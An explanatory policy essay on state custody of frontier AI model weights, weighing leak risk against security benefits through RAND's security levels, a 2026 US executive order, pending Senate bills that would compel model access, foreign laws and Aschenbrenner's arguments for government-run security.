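# State custody of frontier AI models and the record of leaked government hacking tools

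## What state custody means and what can leak

State custody of an AI model means that a government body holds a working copy of the model or controls who may use it. The idea arises for frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, because developers can no longer be sure that all of them would be harmless if anyone could use them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Tests of a later model might show it to be so dangerous that nobody wants it released. Would giving that model to a government make it safer, or would it add a place from which the model can leak?

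Governments keep some dangerous things under guard for decades, but they also lose some. The Washington Times (2017) reported that by late 2017 the US government had lost control of classified hacking tools that others then used in large attacks at home and abroad. The best known is EternalBlue, which came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. Whether that record counts against state custody depends a good deal on what the government would receive, and people use "custody" and "access" for very different arrangements.

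### Weights, exploits and proliferation

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training until the model performs well. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND, explains why this file matters more than anything else a developer owns. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models, but puts the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Someone who steals the file also needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the layout of the network that the numbers fit into), and may be able to work out the architecture from the file itself.

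Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a thief can take a model's weights without the owner noticing, as SecurityWeek pointed out in its coverage of RAND's work. The owner also cannot recall the stolen copy. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked irreversibly: a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Both models came from companies, not governments.

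A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should prevent, such as reading another user's files. An exploit is code that uses such a flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not fixed, so called because the maker has had zero days to fix it. Once the maker releases a patch to fix the flaw and a user installs it, exploits for that flaw stop working on that user's machine.

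Proliferation is a term from nuclear policy, used here to mean the spread of a capability to people or states that its holder did not choose to give it to. It does not include release, in which a company chooses to publish its model's weights for anyone to download.

### Degrees of government involvement

In the lightest form of state custody, a developer tells the government about a model but hands over no software. The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a U.S. House bill from Representative Moran, would require certain developers to submit reports to the Secretary of Commerce. The state would then hold only documents. Nobody can run a document, but a leaked one can still do damage, for instance by explaining which request got a model to write a working attack.

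In the next arrangement, government staff use the model through the developer's interface. They send requests to the developer's computers and get answers back, much as paying customers do, though perhaps with earlier access or fewer restrictions. The state holds accounts, passwords and whatever its staff have made with the model.

Public statements about "access" often leave open how much it covers. Google and Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to give the federal government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed the following month, set up a voluntary scheme for "covered frontier models", meaning models whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that the director of the NSA determines. Under the order's text, published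 in the Federal Register, developers can provide "access" to such models under cybersecurity and insider-risk protections. That could mean an account or, on a broad reading, the file. Conner (2026) complained in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published the detailed framework in mid-October. Developers can choose whether to provide access, but they cannot opt out of having the NSA assess their models, Breaking Defense (2026) reported.

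Government staff, or examiners working under government rules, can also test a model on the developer's premises. They may see far more than a customer does, including internal records and versions of the model that are never released to the public. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal from November, calls for independent examiners inside AI companies and compares them with the Pentagon staff who work inside weapons contractors' plants. The state obtains test results, notes and whatever the examiners remember. The weights stay with the developer, as they do when the state uses a model through an interface. Both arrangements can be called "access without transfer".

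A government can also control who uses a model without holding a copy of it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, reported in July that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, treats a June directive to Anthropic as a sign of the same shift, in which the question of who may use a model moves out of open politics. Such a veto counts as state custody because the government controls the model's use, but it creates no new copy to steal and, if anything, reduces the number of people who can reach the model. Evidence about agencies losing files therefore has little bearing on it.

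There is already an example of a copy of the weights in a government facility. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado, a supercomputer that the laboratory had moved to a classified network, and that researchers at three nuclear weapons laboratories would share it. A model that runs on a machine's own chips, on a closed network, needs its weights there too. The announcement gives no detail about who at the laboratory can read or copy the weights, which is an important omission. A company called Triad National Security manages the laboratory for the Department of Energy, according to small print at the foot of the page, so a "government copy" may in practice be held by a contractor's employees.

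Los Alamos is an easy case because OpenAI agreed to the arrangement and was already selling o3 to the public. The hard case is a model that the developer will not release but must by law hand over to the state. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would come close to this by requiring developers to give the Secretary of Energy their weights on request.

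A little arithmetic helps with the second copy. Let *p* be the chance that the developer loses its copy over some period, and *q* the chance that the government loses its own. If the two losses are independent, the chance that at least one copy gets out is

$$p + q - pq.$$

With made-up values of 10% for the developer and 5% for the government, that comes to 14.5%. The hand-over makes a leak more likely even though the government in this example is half as likely as the company to leak the model. If the two risks aren't independent, the size of the increase changes, but the total can never fall below *p*. The hand-over can reduce the total risk only by reducing *p*, either because the developer gives up its copy or because the state helps to guard it. If government help cut the developer's risk from 10% to 4%, the total would fall to 8.8%, below the original 10%. But the government might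 have been able to give the same help without taking a copy. The actual sizes of *p* and *q* have to be estimated from evidence.

Public ownership is the fullest form of state custody. The state owns the model or the whole company, along with the weights, training code, data and computers, and becomes responsible for the people who know how everything works. But this does not have to create another copy of the model, because the same staff could keep working in the same building under a new owner. In that case there is no second *q* to add, and the question is whether the state would guard the model better than the previous owner did.

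### Four things that can leak

For most purposes, the worst leak is the weights appearing on the internet, because anyone who has the file can run the model without restrictions or monitoring. Frontier weights run to terabytes, and RAND expected their size to make unauthorized copying easier to spot or prevent. RAND also observed that most users never need to read the file, so whoever holds the weights can put them behind an interface that answers requests and resists copying. Developers have not always done this themselves. According to the speaker in *Security*, a talk for the research organization FAR.AI, weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own laptops.

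A stolen password or access key lets a stranger use a model on the developer's machines until someone cancels it. This differs from a leak of the weights themselves because the developer can cut off access afterwards, although it cannot recover anything the stranger made in the meantime. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) recounts how, in July 2025, a staff member of the Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. The case shows that a government can endanger a model without ever taking custody of it, but it does not prove that agencies cannot hold weights safely.

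Knowledge of how a model was built can also leak. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that drew on 20 experts, examined how this happens. The knowledge is held in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and some of it is small enough to pass on in a conversation or a glance at a screen. The study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. A rival that stole this method before its inventors published it would not have gained a model to run, as it would from stolen weights. But it could have used the method to improve every model it trained from then on, provided it had the chips, data and engineers to do so.

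According to AI Frontiers, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and obtained information about how its researchers design their models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that access to a model's weights can reveal some of the methods behind it, so a government that receives the weights may also gain some of the developer's know-how.

The last thing that can leak is what people make with the model. For a model that is good at hacking, this means newly found vulnerabilities and the exploits for them. The law firm Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security* explains that Executive Order 14409 also provides for a clearinghouse through which agencies and industry would coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, check the findings and distribute patches. The clearinghouse's purpose is defensive, but until users install the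 patches, it may hold a list of zero-days, which is very close to what the NSA lost. Such a list is also far smaller than a file of weights, so defenders can't rely on its size to make theft harder.

The table shows what a government body could lose under each arrangement. It leaves out the developer's losses, which can occur under any of them.

| Arrangement | Weights | Credentials | Know-how | Products |
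|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports about the model | No | No | Some, if reports describe methods | Some, if reports include test findings |
| Use through the developer's interface | No | Yes | Little | Yes |
| Testing on the developer's premises | No | Possibly | Yes, in notes and memories | Yes |
| Control over who gets access | No | Not by itself | Not by itself | Not by itself |
| Copy in a government facility | Yes | Yes | Some, from the weights | Yes |
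| Public ownership | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the government never holds a model's weights, it can't leak them, but it could still leak most of the other sensitive material. Anyone who favors government testing without a transfer of the weights still has to explain what happens to the test results.

### Three views

Part of the dispute over government control of AI is unrelated to leaks. Leicht's *Locked Down* contrasts security hawks, who find uncontrolled AI untenable because it will empower the state's enemies, with people who find the state's desire for control illiberal and dangerous. On the narrower question of proliferation, there are three positions. The first is that the state should hold the most dangerous models, because a company cannot protect them from foreign intelligence services on its own. The second is that the state should not hold them, because every agency and contractor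 with a copy is another place it could leak from. The third is that government staff should test the models thoroughly while the developer keeps the weights.

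## What governments can obtain now and what proposed laws would require

No American law specifically requires a developer to give the federal government a frontier model before release. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill in July 2026 that would create the first such mandate, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). Congress left for the November elections without passing it, so agencies still depend on what developers agree to provide. The government can use older powers, such as export controls, to stop a company from offering a model, but that does not give any agency a copy.

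### Executive Order 14409 and NSPM-11

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains the rules on access to models. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of a model's cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, sets the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may never learn which tests put its model over the threshold. Because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, the scheme would not cover a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

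A participating developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The period ends when those partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still be within the order's terms.

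The order makes this access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, among other things. Insider risk is the danger that someone with authorized access takes, sells or publishes the material. The order sets no standard for any of these requirements and leaves the details to a framework that the agencies were to design. Section 5 says the order creates no right enforceable against the United States, so a company whose model leaked from an agency would have to base its claim on a contract or some other law.

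*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, points out that the scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to join, the criteria covered few models, or the review was too short to find the risks. It also notes that concentrating sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract attackers. That could happen even if no agency received any weights, because participating companies may face probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

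The same briefing describes National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which Trump issued three days after the order. The memorandum directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". It also directs the secretaries of defense and energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the NSA to work with industry on the security of data centers and advanced AI, which could include sharing information, testing systems together and giving technical support. Agencies can give this help without holding a copy of a model, so it could lower the developer's risk of a leak (*p* in the earlier formula) without adding a second risk *q*. But broad availability means more people with accounts, and more copies of the models on networks that cannot connect to the developer's computers.

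Under its final provision, section 3 of the order does not authorize any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. That limit applies only to section 3, and agencies keep the powers they already have under other laws. The Department of Commerce used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

### The June restrictions and what followed

On June 12, 2026, the department directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The dates come from a letter by five Democratic senators, which the Office of Sen. Mark Warner published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). The directive applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it had to turn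 off both models for everyone within hours. Trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26, and the department lifted the export controls on June 30. According to the senators, the undisclosed security concern behind the directive was a narrow jailbreak, meaning a way to get a model past its safeguards.

Analysts in parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5, according to two anonymous sources in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. One of the sources said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements. A U.S. official cited in the article said the NSA's red teams had been using Mythos through Project Glasswing, an early-access program that Anthropic later expanded to roughly 150 organizations in more than 15 countries.

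If those teams had been running their own copy of the model, a directive to Anthropic would probably not have cut them off. The episode is fairly good evidence that they could use the model but had not been given a copy. A practical weakness of that arrangement for the government is that a dispute between one department and a developer can interrupt another agency's work.

OpenAI limited public access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, on June 26. The senators' letter mentions no directive in this case, only "discussions with the Administration". The senators also ask which legal authorities officials rely on when they tell a developer to modify a model, including when they raise the prospect of export controls if the developer doesn't. The senators belong to the opposition and want Congress to write the rules, so their wording is not neutral, but the question is a good one. A company that has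 just seen a competitor turn off two models worldwide may not feel free to refuse a "voluntary" request to change a model or provide access to it.

Conner calls the outcome a de facto licensing system, which section 3 of the order says it does not authorize. The framework was due on August 1 but was still unpublished in mid-October, so outsiders can't check which models it covers or whether the order's language on insider risk has become a rule. Conner also asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers.

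The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic earlier in 2026 was over the terms on which the military could use the company's models. Anthropic refused to let them be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private companies to serve national defense, but instead designated the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute showed that the state can put heavy pressure on a developer, but it did not settle whether a court would let the government use the 1950 law to take a model's weights.

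### The model at Los Alamos

The best-documented case of a frontier model in a government facility is still the one at Los Alamos National Laboratory. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft and deploy "o1 or another o-series model" on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. The laboratory said in its own announcement that Venado would move to a classified network. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, confirmed in *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025) that the move was complete and the model was running by August 2025.

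All these accounts are first-hand, but they describe a model that OpenAI would "deploy" or that was "running" on the machine, and neither word means that OpenAI delivered a file. The closed network implies that the weights are on Venado, but OpenAI could have installed them encrypted and kept the keys, or it could have supplied an ordinary file that the laboratory's administrators can copy. People would say that the government "has" the model in either case, but an insider could steal it far more easily in the second.

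The agreement is also weak evidence about how compelled transfers would work, because OpenAI chose the model, the machine and the partner, and could have negotiated security terms before it installed anything. A developer legally required to hand over its weights would have less bargaining power, so the wording of the law would matter more.

### Two bills compared

S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy within 90 days and require developers to take part. The bill covers any system whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, regardless of what the system can do. On request, a developer would have to provide the materials "necessary to carry out the program", which may include the system's code, training data and weights, and detailed information about its training and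 architecture. If the Secretary of Energy requested all of these, the Secretary would receive the model and most of the knowledge needed to build the next one.

A developer could not deploy a system without complying. Anyone who broke this rule or refused a request would be fined at least $1 million a day, and the fine for refusing a request would apply whether or not the system was deployed. The program would run classified tests, with red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and develop options for government oversight of superintelligence "including potential nationalization". It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

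Warner's U.S. Senate bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061), defines a frontier model as one that performs well, or could after modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would develop the evaluations for deciding which capabilities count. At least 21 days before releasing such a model, the provider would have to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center "access" to it, including its weights and the software needed to run it.

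This bill requires a provider to "make available" access that includes weights, but it doesn't specify where the weights must be. Summaries tend to say that the weights go to the NSA, which is the natural reading, and King & Spalding advise developers to prepare for the "secure transfer of sensitive model assets". But a developer might argue that it had complied by letting NSA staff work with the weights on a machine in its own building. The NSA might reply that it needs its own copy to run the test-bed that the bill also requires. One added sentence could settle whether the bill creates state custody or access without transfer.

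The table sets out the main terms of both bills.

| | S. 2938 (Hawley and Blumenthal) | S. 5061 (Warner) |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Secretary of Energy | NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center |
| Models | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Strong performance at tasks that pose serious risks |
| When the duty applies | On request | At least 21 days before release |
| What the developer provides | Code, data, weights and details of training, if necessary for the program | Access, including weights and the software to run the model |
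| Minimum fine | $1 million a day | $100,000 a day, after seven days to comply |
| Outsiders who may take part in testing | Independent assessors, where feasible | Infrastructure operators, their suppliers, researchers and other agencies |
| Rules for protecting the model | None specific to the hand-over | A "secure" test environment and limits on what researchers publish |

The timing matters most for a model that its developer decides is too dangerous to release. The duty in S. 5061 depends on a planned introduction into commerce, so if a developer kept the model entirely to itself, the 21-day requirement would never apply and the NSA would receive nothing. S. 2938 counts a company as a developer once it takes steps to begin training a system for commercial use, so the Secretary of Energy could ask for the weights long before any release, or after the company had decided against it. A company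 might object that a model built only for its own researchers was never "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", but it would risk a penalty of $1 million a day if that argument failed.

Neither bill makes release depend on good test results. A developer that complied with S. 2938 could deploy its system even if the Energy Department's testers found it alarming. King & Spalding note that under Warner's bill, the NSA would give guidance for "voluntary vendor actions", and a company could release its model before the agency finished testing. So the government might hold a copy of a dangerous model but have no power under these bills to stop the developer from selling access to it.

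### What the bills require of the agencies

S. 2938 sets no security standard for the materials it lets the Energy Department demand. It does not limit who in the department may handle the weights or how many copies they may make, and it sets no date for deleting them. The bill would also have the program arrange independent third-party assessments "to the extent feasible". These would be classified, which implies some control over the people involved, but the bill doesn't specify whether the assessors would work with a copy of the weights or only query a model that the department runs.

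Warner's bill covers security more fully, but mostly the security of AI developers rather than the government. The NIST board would recommend cybersecurity measures for developers and devise ways for them to evaluate the risk from their own employees. Its members would need a Top Secret clearance. The bill would also set up a pilot program in which the NSA shares intelligence about foreign threats with AI companies under strict conditions. The NSA would have to write policies for how companies handle, store and pass on the intelligence, with audits to check that they comply, and the companies could use it only to defend against such threats.

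S. 5061 has no matching rules for weights that move in the opposite direction, from companies to the NSA. It calls for "the secure provision of access in a secure environment" and leaves the rest to the agency's director. It also directs the NSA to open its test-bed to operators of critical infrastructure, companies that make or maintain their information systems, researchers and other agencies. These users could presumably test a model through an interface without copying it, but the bill doesn't require that design. Nor does it require the NSA to delete any model it receives, so the agency's collection could grow with each release.

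Under either bill, general rules on classified and sensitive information would still apply to an agency, and the agency might add stricter rules of its own. But it is odd that the compulsory schemes in both bills omit insider-risk protection of the government's access when the voluntary order explicitly calls for it. Congress could add this protection without changing the purpose of either bill.

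Warner's text shows another sign of hasty or old drafting. It directs the NSA to use resources provided under Executive Order 14110, which a later order rescinded in January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Where the bills stand

Warner has a second bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026*, which is easy to confuse with S. 5061. He sought the Senate's unanimous consent for it on September 29, 2026, but Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, blocked it by objecting, as Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. The bill would give a new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department access to models at least 45 days before release, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The board would be a civilian regulator, and the period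 would be more than twice as long as the one in S. 5061.

Roll Call's account doesn't specify whether "access" in the 45-day bill includes weights. The board would set enforceable technical standards and security controls for developers. Developers would have to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if the incidents posed an imminent threat to national security. Cruz complained that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He did not mention the danger of leaks in the remarks Roll Call quoted.

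S. 5061 had no cosponsors when the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026), recorded its introduction on July 21. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has support from at least one senator in each party, and its sponsors pressed congressional leaders for a vote in mid-September. In a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they argued that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" after swarms of AI agents had hacked into public websites and systems. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and the Speaker had signaled that the House would not act before the election.

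Senators from both parties were also negotiating a broader bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that their draft would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. This would give the government control over the models' use but no copy of the weights. The talks had stalled by the end of September, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the election.

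On the day Cruz blocked Warner's 45-day bill, Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to Roll Call, the document makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and says it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time". For now, the administration prefers voluntary commitments and keeps export controls in reserve.

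### Other governments

The European Union has a clearer legal power of access than the United States. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Under Article 101, a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 92 does not mention weights. "Technical means" could perhaps cover them, but the mention of an interface suggests that the Commission should often be able to evaluate a model without a copy of it.

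The UK set up its AI Security Institute without a legal power to demand models, so the institute has relied on developers' consent. A US rule against sharing models with foreign governments would therefore affect it directly.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Its 2023 rules on generative AI services require providers to explain their training data and algorithms to regulators during inspections, and to give inspectors the technical and data support they need. Neither text mentions model weights, but both are worded broadly enough to cover them. A Chinese developer would be far less able than an American one to contest a request in court.

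## The case for state custody

The main argument for state custody is that a company can't keep a dangerous model away from a foreign intelligence service. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made it forcefully in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Once a model is powerful enough to change the military balance, the most capable states will make stealing its weights a top priority.
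2. A private company cannot stop a state that does so.
3. A government has means of protecting secrets that no company has.
4. So the government has to take charge of protecting the model.

Two other arguments don't depend on theft. One is that anyone who controls a capability equal to a weapon should answer to the public. The other is that a government needs the best models early to defend its own systems.

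Step 4 leaves open whether an agency should hold the weights or guard them at the company's site. Most people who make these arguments want something closer to the second option.

### Five kinds of attacker

The best evidence for step 2 is RAND's 2024 study of weight security. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They listed 38 methods that could help someone steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees to an armed break-in. With the experts' help, they scored how likely each method was to work for each of five kinds of attacker against a technology company with ordinary defenses.

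RAND defined one security level for each kind of attacker. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Storage of weights on servers only, outside security reviews |
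| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and insiders | Interfaces that resist copying, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight layers |

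Eight of the 38 methods are probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but feasible for states. A company that planned its defenses with criminals in mind may have no defense against those eight. RAND also warns against judging a system's safety by what an attack would cost. Buying or developing a way into a popular web browser might cost $500,000, but a state that already has one can reuse it for very little.

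RAND concluded in 2024 that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that companies would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. RAND expects systems at the lower levels to "likely" stop the relevant attackers, but says only that someone could "plausibly" claim that an SL5 system would stop most of them.

The experts disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If the pessimists are right, neither companies nor governments can protect model weights, and step 3 fails.

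### Where companies stand in 2026

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, describes security at frontier AI companies as "broadly equivalent" to SL3. This is one commentator's estimate, and AI Frontiers considers it impossible to say exactly which level each company has reached. The essay credits Anthropic with some progress towards SL4. The company lets only approved programs run and limits how much data can leave its systems, but it enforces that limit in the network, while RAND's SL4 calls for hardware limits.

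Anthropic's description of its own protections is stronger evidence. Its ASL-3 security standard, quoted in *AI companies aren't planning to secure*, is meant to stop most attackers but not "state-sponsored programs that specifically target us". Those programs are the attackers in step 1, so Anthropic concedes much of step 2.

Reaching SL5 will take years. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that includes security engineers from AI companies and government specialists, published a first draft of a standard in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people working for years, up to $1 billion, and expertise well ahead of anything public. The design puts the weights in enclaves inside a network with no outside connections. Physical limits on bandwidth would stop a thief from sending the weights out even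 if every other defense failed.

The Security Level 5 (SL5) task force wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, on the default path, AI will probably be automating AI research before any company reaches SL5. *AI Security Priorities*, a July 2026 research agenda, still lists protecting model weights against the most capable attackers among the hardest problems in the field.

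Harris and Harris's company, Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), they concluded that all frontier American AI companies are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has sources or access inside them. In an earlier investigation, insiders at AI companies told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models.

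Outsiders can't check the claim that those thefts happened, because the sources are anonymous and parts of the published report are blacked out. Documented thefts would settle most of step 2, but the argument doesn't need them, because a company at SL3 is two levels below what RAND recommends for defending against a top-priority state operation.

One security expert told Harris and Harris that reaching SL4 would take at least one and a half to two years and a "massive investment". Companies that started immediately, in April 2025, could have finished between October 2026 and April 2027 at the earliest. *Closing the AI Security Gap* found only a handful of SL4 measures in 2026, which suggests that companies did not start immediately.

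### What a government can add

Aschenbrenner lists what he thinks only a government can provide: the authority to vet employees intensively, the threat of prison for leaking secrets, physical protection for data centers, and the NSA's knowledge of how states attack. He admits that the government "does not have a perfect track record" on security. He also cites an unnamed expert who thought China could probably still steal the weights after a private crash program. The expert thought only something like a government project could reduce the chance of theft to single digits. This is a rare numerical estimate of the risk, but it is one person's guess, and Aschenbrenner doesn't explain how a government would achieve the reduction.

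The state can vet staff better than companies can, but its advantage is smaller than it seems. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of checks and monitoring for company staff, which they describe as the closest the private sector can come to government clearances. They leave open whether these measures would be strong enough.

On the other hand, national security professionals told Harris and Harris that the process for granting Top Secret clearances is too slow and ignores useful information, some of it public. Harris and Harris think good private firms could vet people better and faster if an executive order let AI companies hire and dismiss staff based on the results. The government would then contribute legal authority, which it can give a company without taking custody of its model.

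People who steal trade secrets can already go to prison, as can people who leak government secrets. Secrecy laws cover more cases, though, such as someone who publishes classified material on principle and gains nothing from it.

Companies would find counterintelligence the hardest part of government security to replicate. The special forces operators and intelligence specialists whom Harris and Harris interviewed insisted that guards and locks would not be enough, and wanted a team that hunts for spies and disrupts foreign operations, if necessary by attacking first. A company that broke into a foreign intelligence service's computers would break the law. But an agency can disrupt a spy ring wherever the weights are, so this is a reason to involve the agency, not necessarily to give it a copy of the weights.

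Governments have plenty of guarded buildings and isolated networks, which are a more natural reason to move the weights into state custody. But in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, writes that no existing facility, including government sites, could make full use of frontier models while defending them against the most capable states. Nevo proposes a study of whether any government sites could be upgraded. Step 3 is therefore true of the government's skills and legal powers, but the government doesn't yet have a suitable building, so an agency that received a frontier model tomorrow would also have to keep it somewhere short of SL5.

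### Who should command a weapon

In another chapter, *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner argues from public authority. He expects superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) to be the most powerful military weapon in existence, at least at first. Democracies put their armed forces under elected governments, so he finds it radical to leave such a weapon to the head of a company. He argues that courts, constitutions and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, while the special governance arrangements of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested".

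The sponsors of S. 2938 rely on a milder form of the argument when they object to letting the industry evaluate itself.

A government with custody of frontier models could still misuse them. Harris and Harris, who favor a national project, worry that a political appointee with a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history. They want checks on the project's leaders in place before the technology exists.

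A more basic problem is that Aschenbrenner's argument is about who commands the model, and giving the government a copy doesn't take command away from anyone. If a company hands over the weights but keeps a copy, its chief executive can still do everything with the model that he or she could do before. To put the model under public authority, the state would need the only copy, ownership of the company, or a veto over the model's use. A veto wouldn't require the company to hand over the weights. Aschenbrenner's reasoning may justify a great deal of state power, but it gives little support to a law that only creates a second copy.

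### Defenders need the model early

Defense is a better reason for a second copy. In the Hoover Institution paper *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) start with what "the worst people in the world" might do with the most advanced models. They want governments to assess these threats independently and prepare countermeasures. They compare this work to vaccine research, in which scientists work with dangerous pathogens, and sometimes develop them, in laboratories with elaborate safeguards. Defending against advanced AI will probably also require advanced AI.

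The case for state custody is clearest in hacking. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a test of how well an AI agent can find and exploit vulnerabilities by itself. A government that gets such a model before criminals get anything similar can use it to look for holes in its own networks and fix them.

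An account with the developer would be enough for much of this work. But Zelikow and colleagues point out that some of it may require classified intelligence, law enforcement records or data from government systems. Analysts might need to use this data with a model or train the model further on it. An agency can't send classified files to a company's ordinary servers, so the model has to be installed where the data is, as it was at Los Alamos. This is the best reason given for keeping a working copy on a government network.

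The argument for defending government networks also conflicts with the argument from theft. Preventing theft means keeping as few copies as possible, all in the best-guarded place, while defending government networks means putting copies wherever the classified data is, and different agencies keep their data on different networks. Supporters of state custody often make both arguments without saying which should take priority.

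Zelikow and colleagues want governments to have enough knowledge of advanced models, and enough access to them, to decide "when and whether to take extraordinary measures to secure them". The institution that evaluates the models would work both inside and outside the companies and protect the companies' intellectual property. Zelikow and colleagues don't propose that the state take every advanced model, but their approach leaves seizure as a possibility in an emergency and calls for close access until then.

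### Guarding the model or holding it

Aschenbrenner writes that his project need not be "literal nationalization". In *IV. The Project* he expects cloud providers, AI companies and the government to form a joint venture, in a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. In a June 2024 podcast interview, quoted in *Control Plane*, he said that at a minimum "intelligence agencies need to run security for these labs."

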